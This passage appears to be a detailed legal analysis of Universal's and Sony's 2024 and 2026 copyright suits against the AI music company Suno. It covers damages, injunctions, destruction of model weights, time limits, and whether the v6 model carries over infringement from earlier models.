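The number of works could also shrink if the court counts albums instead of songs. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and in Bryant v. Media Right (2010) the Second Circuit allowed only one award per album. At 12 songs an album, 60,202 recordings would become about 5,000 works, and the maximum damages would be roughly $750 million. The labels are in a better position in Massachusetts, because the First Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value. It treated the episodes of a television series as separate works in Gamma Audio v. Ean-Chea (1993). Songs may also meet that test, since listeners can stream or buy most of them individually.

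The ceiling rises from $1.81 billion to $9.03 billion if the infringement was wilful, which generally means that the infringer knew its conduct was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk. The labels allege wilfulness for every recording. Suno can answer that it reasonably believed its training was fair use, and that two federal judges later reached that conclusion about training on books. I think this would be a serious argument even if Suno lost on fair use, because a company can be wrong about an unsettled question without being reckless.

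Either side can have a jury set the amount, and juries in music cases have awarded well over the minimum. In Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum, a Massachusetts jury ordered a student who had shared 30 songs online to pay $22,500 for each, and the First Circuit upheld the award in 2013. At that rate, Suno would owe $1.35 billion for the 60,202 recordings. In 2019, a Virginia jury awarded record companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2024.

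The Constitution limits the size of statutory awards. Under a 1919 Supreme Court decision that the First Circuit applied in Tenenbaum, a statutory award is invalid if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense". The Ninth Circuit held in Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022) that a total can be excessive even when the amount for each violation is lawful. That case concerned a $925 million award for automated phone calls, at $500 per call. Suno would surely make the same argument against an award of several billion dollars.

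### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is a better guide to what rightsholders might accept. At its rate of about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum, Suno would pay about $1.7 million for the 560 recordings and $181 million for the 60,202.

The authors settled a narrower dispute, however, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use. Universal and Sony still have a claim over training, so they would give up more by settling. But the authors had a certified class and an approaching trial over files from pirate libraries, while the labels have yet to prove that downloading from YouTube broke the law.

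The number of works is a bigger problem for the comparison. The authors' settlement covered nearly all the books that met its conditions, but the labels say their list is a small fraction of their matches. Suno would be unlikely to pay $181 million if the labels could still sue over the rest. A settlement covering a million recordings at $3,000 each would cost $3 billion, so the two sides would almost certainly have to agree on a much lower price per recording.

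Anthropic could also afford its settlement more easily. Investors had just valued it at $183 billion, so $1.5 billion was less than 1% of its value, while $181 million would be over 3% of Suno's. The authors' deal with Anthropic covered only past conduct. Universal and Sony would presumably also want a licence and changes to Suno's downloads, so the cash payment might be a small part of their deal.

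### What Suno could pay

Suno has announced funding rounds of $125 million in May 2024, $250 million in November 2025 and more than $400 million in June 2026. They total at least $775 million, some of which Suno has presumably spent. An award of about $12,900 per recording in the September 2026 case would use up the full $775 million. The limit for infringement that is not wilful is more than twice that amount per recording, so Suno could face ruin even without a finding of wilfulness. The minimum award of $45 million is less than two months of Suno's revenue.

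Suno cannot pay a judgment with its $5.4 billion valuation, which is an estimate of what the company is worth to investors and would fall after a large award. To stop the labels from collecting during an appeal, Suno would normally have to provide a bond or other security, which might be impossible for an award of more than a billion dollars.

Investors evidently do not expect Suno to owe the maximum. Suno announced its June funding round less than two weeks after the labels asked the court to let them add the recordings that would have raised that maximum above $9 billion. The investors may have agreed to terms before that request, but the labels had said from the start that they would add more recordings.

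Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) describes the longer list as a way to press Suno into a settlement and licensing deals that would probably change its business. That seems right, because a company could be willing to pay a great deal to avoid the risk of a $9 billion award even if it thought the award unlikely.

Other plaintiffs add to what Suno could owe. The music publisher Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. Damages for Reservoir's 1,050 compositions are capped at $157.5 million. The owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights are demanding hundreds of millions in statutory damages in separate California suits, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. A recording and its composition are separate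 works, so Suno could owe both a label and a publisher for the same song.

### Damages, profits and wilfulness after retirement

Retiring the earlier models does not reduce the statutory damages for training them, because it does not undo the copying. Statutory damages are awarded once per work, so keeping the models running would not have raised the range of possible damages either.

Suno's profits are slightly different because they build up over time. Retirement stops the earlier models from earning more, but the labels can still claim whatever those models earned before September 2026. They might also claim some later revenue from subscribers who joined for v5 and stayed for v6. They would need evidence linking those payments to the infringement, and Suno would argue that these subscribers pay because they like v6.

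Wilfulness depends on what Suno knew when it copied the music. The labels can point out that Suno released v4 and all the later models after they sued, although a company learns from a lawsuit only that it has been accused. Retiring the models cannot change what Suno knew in 2023 or 2024, but it could reduce the damages, because juries may consider how much money is needed to deter further infringement. Suno would say it has already stopped, and the labels would answer that it released v5.5 four months after promising Warner to replace its old models.

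### Would the labels still need an injunction?

Universal and Sony want the court to order Suno to stop infringing their recordings and circumventing YouTube's protections. To get an injunction under eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a winning plaintiff must also show that it faces irreparable injury, that money would not be enough, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest.

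Retiring the earlier models gives Suno its best argument against an injunction. If Suno no longer runs those models or trains on the labels' recordings, ordering it to stop may not prevent any future injury.

A defendant cannot avoid an injunction just by stopping when it is sued, since it could start again once the case ends. In Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000), the Supreme Court said that a case becomes moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Even when a case is not moot, the judge may refuse an injunction because repetition is unlikely.

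Suno has commercial reasons not to repeat its earlier training, including its agreement with Warner, but it maintains that the training was lawful and has not publicly promised never to repeat it. Withdrawing a model is an ordinary product decision that a company can reverse. Suno's *Model Availability Update (Sept 11, 2025)* (2025) announced that free users would lose v2 and v3, and gave better sound and faster generation as the reasons. A binding promise to the court would therefore help Suno more than retiring the models.

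An injunction covering only the earlier models would now have almost no effect on Suno. One that also covered v6 would matter much more, but whether the labels can get it depends on whether v6 infringes their rights.

### Destroying the recordings and the weights

Section 503 of the copyright statute lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. It also covers "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles used to reproduce such copies. The judge may choose another reasonable way to dispose of them, or order nothing.

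The stored recordings clearly fall under this section if the court finds that Suno copied them unlawfully. The weights are harder to classify. The labels could argue that the weights are copies, as the Munich court held for six songs, or that the weights resemble a master from which someone can make copies.

The second argument is harder for a record label to make, because Section 114 allows imitations of a recording. A model that produces a soundalike therefore does not reproduce the label's recording in the legal sense, and the label would need evidence that the model can recapture the actual recorded sounds. A publisher could more easily argue that a model reproduces its songs, because a recognisable melody may be enough.

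In the *First Amended Complaint*, the labels request whatever equitable relief is necessary to prevent infringement. This could include destruction, although they do not specifically ask for it, and federal rules let a judge grant relief that a plaintiff did not name. By comparison, The New York Times expressly asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models and training sets when it sued in 2023.

Retiring the models may make an order to destroy them easier to obtain. A judge would hesitate to destroy a product that 2 million subscribers were paying for, but destroying a model that Suno had already switched off would affect few people. The order could still matter to Suno if the company uses the old weights internally, for example to generate training material or to compare them with new models.

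In its settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded but did not have to withdraw its models. Universal and Sony could likewise ask Suno to destroy the old recordings but let it keep its models. Suno would lose little by agreeing if v6 does not need those recordings.

### Do the old recordings and weights still exist?

The old training files very probably still exist. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and if it deliberately destroys electronic files to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavourable to the company. The old training data was still available for fingerprinting in November 2025. According to PayAuthors, Suno said it was preserving relevant data when it asked for a pause in the September 2026 case.

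That summary does not mention weights. But the labels allege that Suno trained its models on their recordings, and the weights could help show what each model learned. Suno's lawyers would therefore take a serious risk by letting the company delete them. The duty also explains why Suno could not have erased everything on 9 September to reassure the labels.

Suno can preserve its old data without using it, by moving the files to restricted storage where its engineers cannot train on them. Suno has not said publicly whether it has done this, and outsiders cannot check. If a court ordered Suno to destroy the files, it would normally do so at the end of the litigation, after the labels and other plaintiffs no longer needed them as evidence.

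### The three-year time limit

The three-year limit on copyright claims does not bar the original infringement claims in the 2024 case, which reaches back to June 2021, before Suno existed. The September 2026 case reaches back only to 18 September 2023, about two months after the beta version came out, so some of the copying is too old to be covered unless the three-year period began after the copying took place.

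The First Circuit is one of the courts that count the time limit from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. The labels will say they could not have known about these particular recordings until they searched the training data. Suno could cite its co-founder's remark on Discord about "proprietary and public data", which the complaint dates to 3 August 2023, a little over three years before the second suit. The labels have the stronger argument, because the remark was too vague to reveal much and Suno then refused for years to say what it had copied.

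If the claim is timely under the discovery rule, the labels can recover damages for older infringements, because the Supreme Court held in Warner Chappell v. Nealy (2024) that the Copyright Act sets no separate three-year limit on damages. If the earliest claims are too late, the labels may still be able to sue over new copies that Suno made for later models, because each infringement starts its own three-year period.

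Judge Saylor's refusal to enlarge the 2024 case may have denied the labels a June 2024 filing date for the claims they wanted to add. Courts sometimes treat an amended claim as if the plaintiff had filed it with the original complaint, but they don't do this for a claim in a separate lawsuit.

Retiring the models neither restarts nor shortens the period in which copyright owners can sue. If Suno made its last copies for the earlier models shortly before it released v5.5 in March 2026, owners could sue over those copies until about March 2029, or later if they discover the copying late. Independent musicians may have extra time, because a proposed class action such as Justice v. Suno generally pauses the period for the people it would cover.

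### Songs that users made with the earlier models

Many users have released songs made with the earlier models on streaming services. A ruling that Suno trained unlawfully would not automatically make those songs infringing, because the copyright owner has to show that a particular song copies protected material. In an early decision in Kadrey v. Meta in 2023, Judge Chhabria rejected authors' argument that everything Llama produced infringed their books because Meta had trained it on them.

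Most songs made with the earlier models are therefore fairly safe from Universal's and Sony's recording claims. But a user who releases a song that reproduces an existing melody or lyric could be liable to the publisher, even if they didn't recognise it, and each new distribution could be a fresh infringement. Retiring the model that made the song does not give the user a defence.

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that paying subscribers own the music they generate. However, under its terms of service, Suno transfers to Pro and Premier subscribers only whatever rights it has in their songs, and does not promise that any copyright exists. US copyright law protects only human authorship, so a user who wrote the lyrics may own them but have no claim to the generated music. That user could sell the song but might be unable to stop others from copying the melody.

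In its terms, Suno also warns that "applicable rights holders" may be entitled to collect revenue from songs distributed on other platforms. It does not identify those rights holders in the clause or say whether the clause applies to songs from the earlier models. For a musician with an old Suno song on a streaming service, the more immediate risk may be a distributor's policy. Believe, for example, accepts songs from Suno's new models but has not extended that policy to the old ones.

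## Does v6 carry over the infringement alleged against the earlier models?

Universal and Sony argue that it does. In their complaint of 18 September 2026, they call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", Schwarzkopp reports. By their account, Suno copied the value of their recordings into its earlier models, those models passed it on to the songs they generated, and Suno then trained v6 on those songs. They say this only conceals the infringement. 葉 (2026) reports in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* that the labels accuse Suno of laundering, because v6 learned from users' interactions with models that Suno had built by mass copying.

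Suno rejects the charge as wrong in both fact and law, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). The company said it had trained v6 on its partners' licensed content, its community's creations and preferences, and its team's accumulated work. 葉's version of the statement has community "interactions" in place of "creations and preferences", though both outlets were presumably translating the same English sentence. If Suno did say "creations", these would include songs that the earlier models generated, and Suno would have conceded much of the factual charge while denying that it amounts to infringement. Suno was still answering the suit through the media five days after the labels filed it, according to Schwarzkopp's *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (2026).

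### Is the charge a claim of its own?

The charge is in the complaint, but not as a separate claim. PayAuthors lists three counts: infringement of post-1972 recordings, infringement of pre-1972 recordings, and circumvention of YouTube's rolling cipher. (Recordings from before 15 February 1972 have had federal protection only since 2018, under a separate part of the statute, but it forbids the same kinds of copying.)

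A plaintiff does not need a new count for every product. In Johnson v. City of Shelby (2014), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must state the facts but need not name the right legal theory. The labels can therefore argue under their existing counts that v6 infringes. They can also win all three counts without proving anything about v6, because Suno's copying for the earlier models would be enough to establish them.

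The charge matters mostly for what a court might order Suno to do now, since v6 is the only generation of models the company still offers. It is also slightly awkward for the labels, because they are attacking a model Suno built under its deals with Warner, BMG and Believe while, Schwarzkopp reports, citing those deals as proof that a market for AI licences exists. The two arguments are compatible if the labels object only to the unlicensed part of v6's data.

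Suno could have carried something over from the earlier models in four ways: through users' preferences, the songs those models generated, the use of those models to label or filter new data, and what its engineers learned.

### Preferences

Suno admits using preferences, so the dispute is about what information they can carry. At one bit each, a billion preferences, or about ten for every person who has used Suno, would contain no more data than 43 three-minute MP3s. Nearly all of that data would be about things like hiss and weak endings, and none of it would encode a particular recording.

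A reward model trained on those choices contains more information than the choices alone, because it has processed the songs themselves. It might learn, for example, to give high scores to a famous chorus that users kept choosing. But it gives v6 only a score for music that v6 has already generated. It can make v6 repeat a tune more often only if v6 first produces the tune, perhaps after learning it from a licensed cover.

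### Old songs as training audio

There is fairly good evidence that Suno trained v6 on songs generated by its earlier models, though the company has not said so outright. According to Schwarzkopp's German paraphrase, Shulman said on Billboard's podcast *On The Record* that v6 builds on the earlier versions' outputs, experience and user data. The labels could use his exact words in court, because a chief executive's statements about the business are generally admissible against the company. The 100 million audio files in Suno's California disclosure are further evidence, since its partners could hardly have supplied that many. But Suno has described the user data in v6 as preference data, and Shulman may have meant only that users compared the old outputs.

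The labels allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one. A developer can go further than training the new model on the old one's finished songs, and make it match the old one's probabilities at every step. The loss is then

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ q(k | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c) log p(k | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c)

Here q is the probability that the old model gives to each possible code k, and p is the new model's probability for the same code. The new model learns from the old model's probabilities for every possible code, not just from the code that came next, so it learns more from each song. This is simplest if both models use the same codes, and would be harder if Suno had replaced its encoder. No public evidence shows that Suno matched probabilities in this way. But both methods are consistent with training v6 from scratch, because the new model can start from random weights.

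A melody could survive this process. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh and colleagues used nonsense lyrics to get Suno to imitate famous songs. They measured the resemblance partly with software that identifies cover versions, which looks for the same composition rather than the same recording. If Suno drew on its library of user songs to train v6, it may have included songs like these, or like the ones in GEMA's and SOCAN's cases.

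Even a low rate of copying could matter at this scale. If one in 10,000 songs generated by the earlier models contained a recognisable existing melody, a collection of 100 million would include 10,000 such songs. Most of the copied melodies would come from hits, because users ask for hits and models memorise them best. If 200 of the songs shared one chorus, v6 could learn that chorus without processing the original recording. Suno could have screened out such songs before training, but it has not said whether it did.

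Research on language models suggests that distillation reduces memorisation without eliminating it. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar et al., 2026) found that distilled models memorised less than half as much training data as models trained in the ordinary way. The distilled models mostly memorised text that was easy to memorise. A simple, much-repeated chorus is probably the musical equivalent, though the study did not test music.

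Language models can also pass on traits that nobody can see in their outputs to models trained on those outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. If music models behaved this way, v6 might inherit traits from v5.5 that no listener could detect in v5.5's songs. But the effect generally did not occur when the two models had different initial weights. Training v6 from new random weights would therefore probably prevent it, and v6 would learn roughly what a listener could find in the old songs.

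The labels' decision not to sue over outputs in the 2024 case is a problem for them here. To prove that Suno infringed their copyrights by training v6 on songs generated by its earlier models, the labels would have to show that at least some of those songs reproduce their recordings, even if Suno made the earlier models unlawfully.

### Labels and filters

Developers often use an existing model to prepare data for the next one. An earlier Suno model, or part of one, could have tagged Warner's recordings by genre and tempo or filtered out poor ones. There is no public evidence that Suno did this for v6. The large language models that wrote some of its text descriptions are not Suno's music models.

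Tags such as "slow soul, female singer, 72 beats a minute" carry almost no protected expression, because copyright does not protect facts and ideas about a recording. Lyrics are protected as part of the composition. Begeek writes that a hack in July 2026 revealed that Suno had taken millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius to train its earlier models. If Suno reused any of those lyrics for v6, songwriters and publishers could object, but record labels could not do so under their recording copyrights.

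If Suno kept the encoder from an earlier model, that would be the most literal kind of carry-over. But an encoder learns to represent any sound compactly and does not normally store particular songs, so the labels would probably struggle to prove that it contains a copy of a song.

Some of the public evidence about what v6 can generate comes from Jason Isbell's proposed class action over artists' identities. Sixteen more artists joined on 24 November, and the amended complaint alleges that v6 still accepts their names as prompts, according to Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. The model allegedly produced folk-punk with an accordion when given the name Franz Nicolay, and salsa with trombones when given Willie Colón, whose name also appeared in the lyrics.

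These results are weak evidence that v6 inherited information about the artists from the earlier models. A language model trained on text about the artists could have turned their names into general descriptions of musical characteristics before v6 generated any music. Houghton reports a Suno spokesperson as saying that the current models do this. Some of the artists' recordings may also be in the licensed data.

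The artists do not need to prove such a connection, because they object to the use of their identities, not copying. They argue that a label's licence for a recording does not include the artist's identity. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November in light of the amended complaint. Houghton sees growing legal risk for Suno in the case, but the order looks procedural and does not show that the judge accepted the artists' arguments.

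### Engineering knowledge

Suno openly credits part of v6 to what its team had already learned. Over three years, its engineers had found out, for example, how large a model they needed and which designs failed. They learned much of this by training on unlicensed recordings, so the labels can fairly call that knowledge a benefit of the copying.

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and discoveries from protection. An engineer who remembers that a certain setting made training more stable has not kept any part of a B.B. King recording. Suno may have gained that knowledge unlawfully, but using it again does not copy the music.

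Courts in trade secret cases sometimes take away a head start that a company gained unlawfully. In Lamb-Weston v. McCain (1991), McCain had used Lamb-Weston's confidential information to develop a blade for cutting curly fries. The Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month ban on products made with the blade, partly to remove McCain's head start. The labels cannot easily rely on this rule, because they released their recordings to the public.

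### Does an imitation of a recording infringe?

Even if Suno did train v6 on old songs, some of which sounded very much like Universal or Sony records, the labels would still have to deal with section 114(b), which allows imitations that consist entirely of "an independent fixation of other sounds". The House committee explained in its 1976 report that this applies even when a performer tries to simulate another's performance as exactly as possible. The right to make derivative works from a recording likewise covers only versions that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the actual recorded sounds.

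The labels could reply that a model's imitation is not independent, because the model calculates sounds using weights that a developer fitted to the original recordings, whereas a hired singer makes her own. Suno can answer that the singer also learned by listening to the record, and that the question is whether the new recording contains the old sounds. Suno's answer seems closer to the wording of the statute, but no US court appears to have settled the point for AI music.

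However, an output can be so close to a recording that it is a duplicate rather than an imitation. An MP3 of a record is a copy, even though the player also calculates its sound from codes. If an old model generated nearly the same codes that the encoder produces from a particular record, the decoder would turn them into nearly the same sound, and a court could reasonably treat the result as a compressed copy of the record. Training v6 on that result would then copy the label's recording indirectly, which can infringe just as direct copying can.

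Music models probably reproduce their training music rarely. In *MusicLM* (2023), Agostinelli and colleagues at Google prompted their music generator with material from its training data and checked whether it continued the music as the original did. They found exact matches for a tiny fraction of examples and approximate matches for about 1%. The codes they compared represented broad features such as melody and rhythm better than fine details of sound, so duplicates of the recordings themselves were probably rarer still. Suno's models are newer and may well be larger, which could make memorisation more common.

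Producer tags are more likely to survive, because they are short and recur in much the same form on many records. One of the earlier models reproduced such a tag without being asked for the producer. If songs containing that tag entered v6's training data, v6 might learn it too.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how much copying of such short sounds the law allows. In Bridgeport v. Dimension Films (2005), the Sixth Circuit held that using even a very small sample of a recording infringes. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone (2016), a case about a horn sound lasting less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's "Vogue". The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Saylor, does not appear to have taken a side. Suno has pleaded that any copying was too slight to infringe, according to PayAuthors.

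Section 114(b) gives Suno no such protection against publishers. If an old output contained a recognisable melody from a song, training v6 on that output would copy part of the composition, whoever sang it. A publisher could therefore make a stronger case for the laundering charge than a record label can. But the September 2026 case concerns only recordings, so Universal's and Sony's publishing companies would have to bring their own claims.

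### Can the labels claim the benefits of the old copying?

Copyright does not give the labels a general right to the value of their recordings, which they describe as moving from one model to the next. In Litchfield v. Spielberg (1984), the author of a musical play claimed that the film *E.T.* had copied it. The Ninth Circuit rejected her argument that a derivative work could infringe without being substantially similar to the original. The labels would face the same objection if they could show only that v6 benefited from their music.

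Benefits matter more once a plaintiff has proved infringement, because the statute lets a copyright owner claim profits that are "attributable to the infringement". Those profits can come from something other than the infringing product. In Frank Music v. MGM (1985), a Las Vegas hotel used songs from the musical *Kismet* in a revue without permission. The Ninth Circuit held that the copyright owners could claim a share of the hotel's and casino's profits as well as the show's, because the show helped attract customers.

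The labels could make a similar claim on v6's revenue, even if v6 contains none of their recordings. They would have to prove that the earlier infringement helped Suno earn that revenue. They would also have to give up statutory damages, which are probably worth much more to them, and claim profits instead. So the argument is sound in principle but unlikely to decide how much Suno pays.

The connection between v6 and the earlier models may be more useful to the labels in the dispute over fair use. If they can show that Suno could not have built v6 without copying their recordings for its earlier models, they can argue that competition from v6 is part of the market harm from that copying. They would not need to show that v6 contains their music. Suno would say that the connection is too remote because many things besides the old recordings went into v6. The strength of the labels' argument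 would depend on how much of v6's ability came from the earlier models, which only Suno's internal records and experiments could show.

Section 502 lets a judge issue an injunction to prevent or restrain infringement. If v6 neither contains nor reproduces the labels' recordings, running it does not infringe them, so an injunction against v6 is harder to justify. A judge could still forbid Suno from repeating the old copying.

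An attempt to stop v6 anyway would also somewhat support Suno's copyright misuse defence. PayAuthors reports that Suno accuses the labels of trying to extend a monopoly over music. Courts that recognise the defence can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner uses it to control something it does not cover. That is a drastic result, and bringing a plausible claim that later fails should not normally count as misuse.

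### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete algorithms built from wrongly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from that data. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. The weight-loss company WW agreed to similar terms in 2022 over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

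The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order could extend to a second generation of models. If Suno trained v6 on songs generated by the earlier models, v6 originated partly from the unlicensed recordings, even if no one can hear them in its output. A rule based on a model's origins, rather than on what it reproduces, would give the labels a remedy they cannot easily get under section 114(b).

But these orders are weak precedents for the labels. The Commission was enforcing consumer protection law, mostly through settlements, and private companies cannot sue under that statute. In copyright cases, a judge can instead use section 503 to order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. If v6 does not contain the labels' recordings and cannot reproduce them, it is hard to see how it counts as either. Schwarzkopp lists damages and an immediate end to the use of the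 recordings among the labels' demands, but not deleting v6.

The orders do help the labels answer one objection that deleting a trained model is too extreme to consider. A judge who found recordings stored in v6 could cite the orders as examples of that remedy in use. The judge would still have to decide whether a narrower measure, such as retraining without the offending songs, would be enough.

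### The case by December 2026

Suno filed an answer to the September complaint on 20 October instead of moving to dismiss it. According to PayAuthors, Suno made some admissions about its training data and denied the remaining allegations, presumably including the charge against v6. A motion to dismiss that charge would have gained Suno little, because the earlier copying alone could support all three counts. Suno can still argue that training on an old model's songs does not infringe the labels' recordings.

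When Suno asked for a pause ten days later, it said both lawsuits were about downloading the labels' recordings from YouTube and training models on them. That fairly describes the counts but leaves out the allegation against v6. PayAuthors reports that Suno expects the 2024 case to help settle whether the training was fair use, whether market dilution is a valid theory, and whether section 1201(a) covers the rolling cipher. None of those rulings would establish what Suno used to train v6.

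The labels have a reasonable argument against a complete pause, because Suno is earning money from v6 now and evidence about how it built the models could take a long time to collect. Suno can answer that if the earlier training was fair use, the laundering claim would largely fail, because there would be no unlawful training to carry over into v6. But if Suno loses on fair use, the labels will still have to prove their case against v6. A partial pause would let the labels investigate v6's training data while the question of who owns 60,202 recordings is on hold.

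Judge Saylor does not appear to have ruled on the request or combined the two cases by early December. Federal rules allow him to combine lawsuits that share legal or factual questions, but doing so now could delay the 2024 case, where the parties had nearly finished gathering evidence before v6 came out. He refused to add the extra recordings to that case partly to avoid such a delay, so he will probably keep the two cases separate at least until he rules on fair use.
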